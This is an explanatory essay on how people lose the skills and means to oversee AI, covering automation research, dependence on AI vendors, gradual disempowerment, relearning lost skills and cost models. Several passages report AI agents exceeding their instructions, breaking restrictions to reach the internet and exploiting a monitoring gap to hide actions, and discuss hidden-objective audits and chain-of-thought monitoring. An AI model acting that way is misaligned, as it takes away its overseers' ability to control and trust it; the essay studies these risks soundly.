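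A human checker isn't always independent either. Sánchez reports that the accuracy of people reading medical images fell sharply when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Even doctors trained to use AI followed bad advice. Doctors can also fail to benefit when the AI is right. In a trial with written cases, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A checker who reaches a view before seeing the AI's answer will probably be more independent, but that takes longer and requires the skill to do the work.

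A company can plant errors to measure how often its checkers miss the same ones. Suppose it hides 200 mistakes in a set of documents and each of two checkers misses 20. If they have only two misses in common, their misses look independent, but if they have 15 in common, the second checker adds very little. The test needs someone who can invent realistic mistakes and knows the right answers, and that person can't plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of.

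Somebody also has to settle disagreements between the checkers. Of the 500 errors in the example, two independent checkers would both catch 405, and only one of them would catch another 90. Somebody must decide which checker is right in each of those 90 cases, and whenever only one checker raises a false alarm. That is far less work than checking everything, so the company could manage with fewer experts. But each expert would need as much skill as before, and perhaps more, because the cases on which two good AI systems disagree are likely to be the difficult ones.

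## What happens when people can no longer oversee AI?

Oversight is people's ability to understand, check, correct and stop what an AI system does. People can lose it in three stages, which need not come in this order: they cannot judge the system's output, they cannot tell whether it is following its instructions, or they depend on it too much to stop it. For example, a bank may know exactly what is wrong with its fraud-detection system and still leave it running because the bank no longer employs enough people to check payments.

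People can become unable to judge AI's output because they have lost the skills or because there is too much of it. When AI produces more material than people can examine, they may start approving it without really reading it, according to *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of earlier research in medicine, journalism, defence and other fields. The review doesn't measure how fast this happens.

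An AI system can also give a good answer while doing something nobody asked for. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, and went beyond their instructions by posting it elsewhere on the internet. A securities lawyer who read the agents' answers might have found nothing wrong. Somebody had to look at what the agents had done to discover the posting, and that takes knowledge of AI systems more than of securities law. A firm with excellent lawyers could therefore still lack this part of oversight.

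### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of the problem before modern AI existed. She wrote about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. A designer automates a plant because people are unreliable, but still leaves people the tasks the designer couldn't automate. Those tasks are usually watching the machinery and taking over when it fails.

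Operators need practice to take over from an automated system, and automation deprives them of it. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. After years of watching a screen, an expert may be a novice again, and the emergency that requires him to take over is probably harder than the work he used to do. He also doesn't know what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.

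Watching is difficult too, because after about half an hour even highly motivated people can no longer keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for operators to check a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do, since they have no good standard for judging those decisions.

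The trouble may take a generation to appear, because the first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand and still benefit from that experience. Their successors never get it. At one automated plant that Bainbridge knew of, operators switched the process to manual on the night shift when no managers were present, apparently to keep their skill.

Bainbridge's own remedies limit the argument. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Where a process is simple and cheap to shut down, she recommended that it shut itself down, so that nobody has to rescue it. A lot of office work done by AI can also be paused. A law firm, for example, can usually leave a contract until Monday. The ironies therefore matter most for work that can't be interrupted, such as flying an aircraft.

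Another objection is that automation prevents more accidents than people cause when they take over clumsily. Commercial flying became much safer while airlines were automating their cockpits. That is a good reason to automate, but it is less reassuring to people who want to take over because they no longer trust the automation.

The remedies also have limits. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, and Bainbridge found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to act intelligently. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point to training, procedures and design in general. Engineers often use these to make people's behaviour less variable, but few would work if people didn't adapt them to circumstances. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) used case studies from three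 fields to identify where the ironies Bainbridge described still persisted.

### Too dependent to stop

The comparison with offshoring is closest when people depend on an AI system too much to stop it. A company that has closed its own factory has little bargaining power with its foreign supplier. If the supplier raises prices or lets quality slip, the company has to accept it for as long as leaving would cost more than staying.

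The US military had this difficulty with Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that it would not let a vendor restrict "a critical capability", according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). President Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* explains that he gave the Pentagon six months because the technology was already embedded in military platforms. The Pentagon officially labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk but could keep using its product during those six months.

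Some military users didn't want to stop using Claude even then. The Star's *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that some were delaying the change and others were preparing to go back to Claude because they expected the dispute to end. One IT contractor said career IT staff hated the order because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI", and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers.

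These people preferred Claude to the alternatives, but nothing in the reports suggests they had forgotten how to do their jobs without it. Integration and habit were enough to make a government hesitate to stop using a product it could replace with another company's. If the users had also lost their skills, and no other AI had been acceptable, stopping would have been much harder.

The more it costs to stop using an AI system, the more evidence people need before they stop. Take the insurer whose employees need four months to relearn how to assess claims. Suppose it suspects that its AI system is acting against its instructions in a way that could cost $100 million, and an investigation would take a year. With the system off, the insurer loses $2 million a month until its employees can do the work. In the formula for the expected loss, min(*D*, *T*) is four months, so stopping costs $8 million.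 On these invented figures, stopping is worth it only if the chance of the $100 million loss is above 8%. If the employees could relearn in one month, the threshold would be 2%. An insurer that put the chance at 5% would switch the system off if its employees needed one month to relearn the work, but leave it on if they needed four.

An insurer that ran its own open-weight model would face the same cost of stopping.

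A buyer also has some power over a foreign factory, because the factory's owner wants to be paid, and has similar power over an AI company. But if the AI system itself is acting against its instructions, threatening to switch suppliers may not change what it does.

### Institutions that no longer need people's work

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a related argument about whole societies. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because governments and markets need their work. A government that depends on taxpayers, officials and soldiers has reason to educate them and to avoid antagonising them. Consumers can buy coffee because somebody pays them for their work. Officials can question an order, and workers can go on strike.

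If AI does most of this work, people lose that power even if no AI system tries to take it. They can still vote, but a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less to lose by ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil, which depend less on their citizens. Competition makes the change hard to resist, because a company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't.

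Obvious remedies can move the problem somewhere else. If the government taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income, people have money again, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent and, in the worst case, lead to human extinction.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues from incentives but doesn't measure how quickly they would take effect. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming uninterrupted technical progress in AI. If progress stalls while people are still doing half the work, they keep much of their power. Norway also complicates the oil comparison. It has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Countries with such institutions might keep them when AI arrives. Governments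 also already look after pensioners, who mostly don't work, although pensioners live in countries where other people do.

AI company leaders may oppose this outcome but be unable to prevent it alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he and its president, Greg Brockman, strongly disagreed with the idea of gradually handing control to AI, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. But he added that preventing it would require companies to account for competitive pressure, the same pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe.

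Keeping human skill would only partly answer the argument. A strike is powerful when an employer needs the strikers. If an AI system can do their work more cheaply, the employer can ignore even the most skilled workers. Their skill matters again if people decide to switch the system off, because the workers can then take over.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

In one recent case, a developer deliberately stopped its own most capable systems. On 20 September 2026, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent broke its restrictions by reaching the internet. NDTV Profit reported that staff had to stop the run by hand, two and a half hours after an alert, because an automatic switch had not worked. A few days later, OpenAI paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools (software through which a model can act). It said the pause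 would last until it had confirmed that the gap in its controls was closed and had done more red-teaming (attacking its own defences to find weaknesses). It would not resume training the model involved, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. In The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, apparently counting from the day it stopped the first run. The wider pause began around 25 September and lasted about six days. This was OpenAI's second halt in three months. The first followed a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again.

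OpenAI kept using AI during the pause. It set teams of AI agents to try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI may have used less capable models for this, or it may have treated the tests as an exception. Brockman also told an interviewer that during a security sprint OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to securing its systems, again with the help of AI models, though he may have meant a different period. Neither account describes staff working without AI, so the pause is poor evidence of how well they could have managed without it.

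It does show that a company can stop its most advanced work for several days when it has a reason. But a training run is probably one of the easier uses of AI to stop. A week's delay may lose OpenAI money and part of its lead over competitors, but it doesn't leave patients untreated. A hospital that depended on the same model would have had to weigh the security problem against the harm to patients from shutting it off.

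Governments may be less willing to stop than companies. That same week, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay ahead.

### Can AI help people oversee AI?

People may be able to oversee an AI system without matching its skill. Shareholders who can't audit a company's accounts can rely on an auditor, and people could likewise rely on other AI systems to check an AI's work and explain its faults. They could also use interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, to find out what the model is doing without repeating its work.

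In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI models argue for different answers to a question about a story. People who judged the debate without having read the story chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. This is good evidence that people can judge an answer they could not have produced. But the debaters could quote from the story, and a program confirmed that the quotations were real. A dispute over a diagnosis or a company's strategy often has no such text to settle it.

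*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, tested whether four teams could discover a hidden aim that researchers had trained a model to pursue. Three teams found it, using interpretability among other methods. The fourth failed, but it could only send the model messages, as a customer would. The teams were specialists looking for an aim that somebody had planted, so an ordinary company would probably do worse, especially if it rented a closed model that it couldn't look inside.

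Developers also use AI to read the reasoning that models write out while they work, a practice called chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* listed expanded use of this monitoring among the company's new safeguards in August 2026. Brockman has warned, however, that it may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it out. Bainbridge anticipated this difficulty when she wrote that if people must check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods they can follow, at a speed they can follow, even when that is less efficient. But a developer racing others has a reason to choose the more efficient method.

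The evidence on OpenAI's own monitoring is mixed. OpenAI says its tests found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, however, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. Outside specialists were therefore still finding problems that the company and its AI monitors had missed. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified the fixes.

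AI-assisted oversight could help a lot when people can't judge an AI system's output or tell whether it is following its instructions. It helps much less when people depend on a system too heavily to stop using it. For example, an insurer that switches off a suspect system still needs somebody to assess claims, and a second AI system could do that only if the insurer trusted it more than the first.

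### Who would rebuild the skills?

People might not notice that they had lost oversight. A government that slowly loses the ability to question its AI systems might see only better services and lower costs. Kulveit and colleagues point out that many institutions have no outside standard for measuring how well they serve people. They suggest tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Such measures would show how much people have handed over to AI, but not whether they could take it back.

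The people most likely to notice that AI is no longer being overseen properly are those who did the work before AI, because they can compare, but they may be close to retirement. A regulator could test this more directly by having some staff work without AI, or by asking a company to show that it can switch a system off. Either test would have to happen while some people could still recognise good work.

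It is also unclear who would pay to maintain human skills. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "anticipatory disinvestment" for when companies and workers stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take over the task, even though it can't do it yet. A student who expects AI to read X-rays in ten years has little reason to train as a radiologist now. Bainbridge noticed a similar problem with reliable machines, which may need the most spending on training because their operators so rarely step in. That spending is hard to justify to a finance director, because the better the system works, the less necessary the training seems.

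A single company has little reason to pay for training if its competitors don't, and much of the benefit would go to other people. If a bank can keep payments moving with its AI switched off, its customers benefit, but so do the shops they buy from. Governments would therefore probably have to pay for some of the training or require companies to provide it. They can do this more easily before they too depend heavily on the same systems.

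Nobody would need to rebuild every skill. Judging whether an AI system's output is acceptable requires people who know the subject, though perhaps only a few in each field. Diagnosing what a system is doing requires AI specialists, who could work for many organisations at once. A country could plausibly train several hundred of them.

Running a country's hospitals, power grid and payment systems takes many more people than a few experts. But the skills to run these essential services matter most if the country is already too dependent on AI to stop it. People with judgement and diagnostic skills can recognise that a system should be switched off, but they can switch it off only if someone can keep the water running and treat emergencies in the meantime. The service could be much worse than usual and still be enough. A hospital that handled only urgent cases for three months would give its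 other doctors time to relearn their skills, though they might have to learn partly from an AI system they had stopped trusting.

Rebuilding is also easier if people can switch off part of a system. If a country's hospitals all depended on one model, the country could remove it from one region at a time and send in experienced staff from the others. Those other regions would still be relying on a suspect system, so this would work only if the danger was moderate or slow to develop. If the danger was immediate, the country would have to rely on the skills its people still had.

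## Can lost skill be rebuilt, and is it cheaper to keep it?

Companies rarely take away a machine that works, so it is hard to find out how long people take to relearn a job after leaving it to a machine for years. A Finnish firm took one away in 2015. Researchers learned of it by luck, when an accountant they were interviewing about automation mentioned it.

### The Finnish firm that gave up its accounting software

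*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) calls the firm AccComp to hide its identity. AccComp had nearly 1,000 employees, and its services included bookkeeping for other companies. Part of that work was depreciation, which spreads the cost of a purchase, such as a €100,000 machine, over several years. In Finland, the depreciation a company records in its accounts can differ from the amount it deducts for tax. For example, it may record a year's depreciation now and deduct it later. Accountants have to track these differences, sometimes for many years, and mistakes are hard to trace to their source.

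AccComp's accountants used a specialised program for this. They typed in what each asset had cost and how they wanted to depreciate it, and the program calculated both sets of figures and filled in the tax forms. It also added the explanations that tax officials were likely to ask for. The accountants trusted it with good reason, since neither the tax office nor the auditors ever complained. They rarely opened the built-in guide to its calculations. They also paid little attention to training on new tax rules, because the vendor would add those rules to the program.

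In 2015 AccComp's managers replaced the program with a general accounting system to make the company's software more uniform. The new system had no special functions for this work, so the accountants had to do much of it in spreadsheets. They had been able to say what features they wanted, but they didn't know everything the old program did. For example, it allocated depreciation differences to the assets they belonged to. Whoever chose the new package left this step out as a "luxury feature" without realising what it was.

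Nobody did the allocations by hand either, and the balance sheets stopped matching. According to the 2018 paper, this went on for two years, but an accountant quoted in it says they noticed after one. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a longer analysis of the same case, reports that clients and the tax agency started asking about mismatches some months after the change. Clients wanted to know how they could trust AccComp's figures. One accountant said the firm would have faced sanctions if it had not corrected them.

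To recover, the accountants read the tax regulations and the old program's manual. They could still view past clients' records in the old program, so they copied its finished tax forms into spreadsheets, worked out its rules from them and compared their own calculations with its results. They solved awkward cases together and wrote manuals for later employees. AccComp sent them on courses run by the Chamber of Commerce and made attendance compulsory, which it had not done before. For the hardest cases, it paid the old program's vendor, whose consultants traced the missing differences and produced correct reports.

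By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving, according to the 2023 analysis. The recovery had therefore taken up to two years and was not complete. This is at best a rough guide to relearning time, because the accountants had other work to do and didn't know at first that anything was wrong.

The evidence comes from a small number of people's memories. The 2018 paper used 18 interviews with 16 people, but only three of them had worked with both systems. The 2023 analysis added seven interviews, the last in 2020, and counted four people who had lost skill themselves. Nobody tested the accountants before or after. AccComp had used the program for more than a decade according to the first paper, but for seven years according to the second. The program followed fixed rules and was not AI in today's sense. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that organisations wrongly expect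 human ability to return once they remove an AI system, but supports this mainly with the 2018 paper and older work on automation.

The case is much better evidence of how people lose track of a skill. Competent accountants who were legally responsible for the work didn't know which parts of it they had stopped doing.

### The rusty accountant and the one who had never learned

Two of the accountants had learned different amounts before they came to rely on the program. Sue, as the 2023 analysis calls her, had been at AccComp for 15 years and had managed depreciation before the program arrived, but had since forgotten how. Amy joined at about the time AccComp introduced the program. According to the 2018 paper, she had no manual skill to lose because she had never done the work without the program. The 2023 analysis more cautiously says that she knew the standard cases well but had never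 learned the finer points as Sue had.

While the program was running, Sue and Amy submitted the same correct forms, so a manager would have counted both as able to handle depreciation. Neither paper reports whether Sue recovered the skill faster than Amy learned it, which is the comparison that would matter most for AI. Sue presumably had an advantage, because she had once known what the finished work required.

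AccComp had tried to keep the skill by making one accountant responsible for following changes in the rules and teaching the others. That accountant disliked the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards, so the firm lost most of the expertise it had kept.

### How fast do people forget?

Psychologists have measured forgetting much more carefully than this, though mostly for simpler skills. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combines results from 457 reports on skills that involve some physical movement. People who stopped using such a skill had lost half of the accuracy they gained from training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed they gained after about 13 months.

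Office work is mostly mental, and people seem to forget mental skills faster than physical ones. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 articles. People retained their skill better on physical tasks than on mental ones, and better on tasks that depended on speed than on those that depended on accuracy. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by an average of 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a person who was average at the end of training would then score at about the 8th percentile of the newly trained group.

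These figures measure how much skill people lose, but not how long it takes to relearn. People generally relearn faster than they first learned, even when they seem to have forgotten everything. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this on himself in the 1880s by memorising lists of meaningless syllables. A month later, relearning a list took him about a fifth less time than learning it had. An experienced accountant relearning the job would probably save more, because professional knowledge has far more structure than a list of syllables. But no study has measured the saving for someone who has left the work to AI for ten years.

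### Pilots without their automation

Airline pilots are a closer match for the people who will supervise AI, because they work every day while automation does much of the flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a study in which 16 Boeing 747 pilots flew a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying. All had learned to navigate without a computer during their initial training, but none still practised it.

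The pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even though only two of the 16 ever practised with all the aids off. They did much worse at keeping track of the flight. They could tune the old navigation radio and reach the beacon, but later seven of them missed the point where they should have abandoned the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a navigation error.

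Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail and secretly disabled the warnings. Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong. But when one altimeter lagged, three-quarters of the pilots followed it away from their assigned altitude, although other altimeters were correct. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots worked out the cause, but only after a stall warning had gone off.

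The experiment did not test the pilots before they began using automation, so pilots may have always made some of these errors. They were also flying to an unfamiliar airport with a copilot who had orders not to offer advice. Even so, the pattern matches older research, in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their physical skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and picture where they were. American rules allow for this difference. A pilot who has not flown for almost two years may still fly alone in clear weather, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months.

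Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the simulation made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow what the automation is doing keep more of their skill, though a correlation among 16 people can't establish that. If this is true, supervising AI could preserve some skill, provided the supervisor works out the next step before the AI takes it, which AccComp's accountants had stopped doing.

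Casner and colleagues warn that their results depend on pilots having mastered the skills in the first place. A future pilot who has never flown for long without automation might not fly by hand as steadily as these 16 did.

### The US Navy's return to the stars

The US Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation, the art of finding a ship's position from the stars, and later brought it back without a crisis forcing it to. The Naval Academy had taught the subject for more than a century when it dropped the course in 1998, and the Navy ended the remaining training in the fleet in 2006. The Navy resumed training ship's navigators in 2011, and the academy resumed teaching the subject in 2015, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015). *Navy Reinstates Celestial Navigation Course* adds that the Navy made celestial navigation a lasting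 requirement for officers.

Accounts differ on why the Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation. The Los Angeles Times attributes the return to the danger of cyberattacks on GPS, the satellite system that replaced the sextant. In HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars*, one instructor cites such fears, but a Navy spokeswoman says they played no part in the academy's decision. In Michigan Public's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* (2016), the admiral in charge of training says the Navy also wanted officers to understand the fundamentals, so that they wouldn't follow a screen blindly.

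When an instructor asked a class of 20 midshipmen whether anyone had ever found their position by the stars, one raised her hand hesitantly and another wavered. The Navy could teach them because the skill had survived elsewhere. The US Merchant Marine Academy in New York had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, and one of its instructors, Captain Timothy Tisch, shared his materials with the Naval Academy, which had also kept its sextants.

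A retired captain tried to preserve the skill by founding a society for celestial navigators in the early 1980s. It grew to more than 500 members but closed in 2002 because, he said, the old navigators had all died.

The Navy restored only a modest ability. The academy gave brief lessons instead of the full course it had once required, and even a skilled navigator with a sextant can be off by a mile and a half. Celestial navigation is also unusually easy to write down, since it consists of measuring angles and looking up values in tables. The Navy's experience shows that an institution can restart a well-documented skill after a gap of several years, but GPS was working throughout, so the Navy never had to find out how quickly new navigators could take over.

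### Who would teach?

In all of these cases, somebody still knew how to do the work. The Navy had Captain Tisch, AccComp had the vendor's consultants, and Raytheon had its retired Stinger builders. When a country has offshored an industry, the people who could teach it may be abroad, but they are usually still practising.

A workforce can learn much faster when another one is doing the same work and has a reason to teach it, as the Arizona factory of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, shows. TSMC announced the factory in 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed this to 2025, saying it couldn't find enough workers in Arizona with the skills to install the equipment. It brought experienced technicians from Taiwan, over the objections of local unions, and sent American engineers to its Taiwanese factories for long periods of training. The plant was producing advanced chips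 by the end of 2024, ahead of the revised schedule. The Americans weren't exactly recovering a lost skill, because TSMC had developed these processes in Taiwan.

If companies everywhere give a kind of work to AI, there may be no equivalent of Taiwan to help them relearn it, and they might not get help from the AI's developer either. The people who wrote AccComp's old program had to understand depreciation to put its rules into code. An AI developer can build a model that calculates depreciation without employing anyone who understands it, because the model learns from examples.

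A skill is unlikely to be lost completely. Companies and countries will adopt AI at different speeds, some clients will pay for human work, and some universities will keep teaching subjects that industry has automated, as the Merchant Marine Academy did. The people who still have the skill could teach others, but there might be very few of them, and every company hit by the same failure would want them at once.

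### AI as a teacher

AI itself could do much of the teaching. The trials of AI tutors and assistants described earlier suggest that people learn well from AI when they do the work themselves and the AI gives hints or comments. A patient tutor that can invent unlimited practice cases would greatly help somebody like Amy, and it could teach thousands of people at once.

During an outage or after a sudden ban, a company can't use AI to do the work or to teach people how to do it, but other failures leave time for lessons. If AI becomes too expensive to do all the work, the company may still be able to afford a few hours of tutoring a week. A chip shortage or a model's announced retirement would also give some warning.

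In some subjects, an AI system that people have stopped trusting is worse than no teacher, because a beginner can't tell which lessons are wrong. Beginners can still use it where a machine can check the work, as with code and mathematical proofs, but a medical student has no such check on a plausible but mistaken explanation of an X-ray. A hospital could use an older model from before the fault if it had kept a copy.

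After AccComp's accountants lost their program, they found another way to learn from it, by studying its old output. This worked because the program followed fixed rules, so the same kind of asset always produced the same kind of entry. A company that saves its AI system's past work will have thousands of finished examples, which is much better than having none. But a modern model may have treated two similar cases differently for reasons nobody can reconstruct, and the company needs someone who can tell which examples are good.

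AI therefore shortens relearning most when people train with it before they need the skill. For example, a company's AI system could give staff a difficult case every week, let them solve it alone, and then show them its answer.

### Are companies still hiring beginners?

People who will later teach a skill have to start as beginners, and companies seem to be hiring fewer beginners for work AI can do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), by Guy Lichtinger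 and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini, found a similar fall in junior jobs at American companies that had adopted AI, mainly because they hired fewer people rather than dismissing more.

AI may not be the main cause. American interest rates rose steeply from 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic then cut back. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues controlled for shocks that affect a whole firm, but a firm that is short of money may stop hiring beginners first. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or working hours in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). The Danish data cover an early period and a different labour market, so the American figures could still be right. AI seems likely to be one cause, but the size of its effect is unknown.

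Hiring figures may also not show the problem, because a company could keep hiring as many beginners as ever and still end up without experts. Amy had a job at AccComp the whole time. In an interview for *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating* (Athow, 2025), Joona Ruissalo, who worked on the 2023 analysis of AccComp, warned that juniors who mostly evaluate AI's output get fewer chances to become experienced.

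### How long would the experts last?

Suppose a country has 100,000 experts in a field, with 30-year careers and evenly spread ages. About 3,300 retire each year and 3,300 beginners replace them. If the beginners stop coming, the number of experts left after *t* years is 100,000 × (1 − *t*/30). After 10 years there are 66,700, and after 20 years 33,300, all of them within 10 years of retirement.

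For the first ten years, the loss is easy to overlook. By then the field still has two-thirds of its experts, all with at least ten years' experience, and AI has probably reduced the demand for them by more than a third. The difficulty becomes clear when someone tries to reverse the loss. Suppose training takes five years, each beginner needs the same expert throughout, and an expert can train only one beginner at a time.

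If the country restarts training after 10 years, 50,000 of the 66,700 experts will still be working five years later. They can train 50,000 beginners in that time, which brings the total back to 100,000.

If the country waits 20 years, only half of the 33,300 experts will stay for the full five years, so they can train 16,700 beginners. The total after five years is still 33,300, because as many experts have retired as beginners have qualified. It is unchanged after another five years, because the last of the old experts have gone and the new ones have each trained a successor. The total then doubles every five years. The country gets back to 100,000 about 20 years after it restarts training, compared with five years if it acts a decade sooner.

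This example is deliberately severe. If each expert could teach four beginners at once, the late start would produce 83,300 experts in five years. Many subjects allow that, although surgery may not. Companies also haven't stopped hiring. If intake fell by a fifth, the field would shrink to 80,000 over 30 years and stay there.

In another respect the example is too optimistic, because it counts everyone who hasn't retired as an expert. If AI has done the work for 20 years, the remaining 33,300 may all be as rusty as Sue was.

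### Keeping or rebuilding

Even if a company can rebuild a lost skill, keeping it may be cheaper. As an invented example, suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of losing its AI for 200 days. Each day without the work costs $50,000. Staff who have lost the skill need 120 days to relearn it, and the teachers and courses cost $1 million.

1. If the firm does nothing, a failure costs 200 × $50,000 = $10 million. At a 1% chance, that is $100,000 a year on average.
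2. If the staff have kept their skill and can do all the work, the firm loses nothing in a failure. Held skill therefore saves $100,000 a year on average, before the cost of keeping it.
3. If the firm rebuilds, it loses 120 days' work, or $6 million, and pays $1 million for the training. That makes $7 million, or $70,000 a year on average, so rebuilding saves $30,000 a year compared with doing nothing.

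Keeping the skill is the better choice if it costs less than $70,000 a year, the difference between the two savings.

If *R* is the cost of the training and the other symbols are the same as in the earlier formula, upkeep is worth at most *p* × *h* × min(*D* × *c*, *T* × *c* + *R*) a year. The first term in the bracket is the cost of waiting for the AI to come back, and the second is the cost of relearning. The example assumes that people must do the work in every such failure, so *h* is 1. The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in one row that changes two.

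| Change to the example | Most that upkeep is worth per year |
|---|---|
| None | $70,000 |
| The failure lasts 30 days | $15,000 |
| The failure lasts two years | $70,000 |
| Relearning takes 30 days | $25,000 |
| The firm waits six weeks before it starts retraining | $91,000 |
| Nobody can teach the skill, so the firm cannot rebuild it | $100,000 |
| Nobody can teach it and the failure lasts two years | $365,000 |
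| The yearly chance of failure is 5% | $350,000 |
| Another AI model can take over in nine failures out of ten | $7,000 |
| Without skilled staff, the firm takes an extra 90 days to notice the failure | $115,000 |

A short failure doesn't justify spending much to keep a skill. Only people who already have the skill can help, but the loss they could prevent is small. If the firm can rebuild the skill, the loss stops once people have relearned it, so a failure that lasts longer than that doesn't strengthen the case for keeping it. If nobody can teach the skill, the loss grows with every month of the failure. The availability of teachers therefore matters most in the longest failures.

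A spare AI model lowers the value of upkeep more than any other change in the table. For ordinary outages, a firm that can switch to a second provider should usually pay for that before it pays for upkeep. But the firm can't count failures that affect both models at once among the nine in ten.

Rebuilding lost skill isn't always worthwhile. Training costs $1 million, as much as 20 days of lost work, and retraining saves the firm money only if the failure lasts more than 140 days.

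The calculation also treats a 1% chance of losing $7 million as equal to a certain loss of $70,000. A large bank can reason this way, but a $7 million loss might bankrupt a small firm. Over 30 years, a 1% yearly risk adds up to a 26% chance of at least one failure, so a small firm might sensibly pay more than $70,000 to avoid that risk. A hospital would also have to count deaths.

### What upkeep buys

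If a day of an employee's time costs the firm $500, then $70,000 a year pays for 140 days. Ten employees could each work without AI for 14 days a year, a little more than one day a month. According to the 2025 review, people who never practise lose half of their trained accuracy in about six and a half months, so monthly practice would at least prevent gaps that long. Whether it would keep someone fully competent probably depends on the job. A physical routine would need less practice than diagnosing unusual faults, which Casner's pilots found hard even when they said their airlines had them practise it.

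The firm may not need to keep everyone in full practice. It could keep up-to-date manuals and a few employees who know the work well enough to teach it. If this shortened relearning from 120 days to 40, a failure would cost $3 million instead of $7 million, so it would be worth spending up to $40,000 a year on. AccComp's experience suggests having at least two such employees, preferably not both close to retirement. Several firms could also share them, much as the Navy benefited from an academy that had kept teaching for its own reasons.

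In Athow's interview, Ruissalo and his colleague Esko Penttinen also suggest that staff could meet regularly to solve unusual cases, train without automation, and justify some of the machine's results in periodic audits. Neither researcher offers a test of these measures. AccComp already had training sessions and a program with built-in explanations, but the accountants ignored both because nothing obliged them to pay attention. An exercise that requires them to produce a correct tax form without help would be much harder to ignore.

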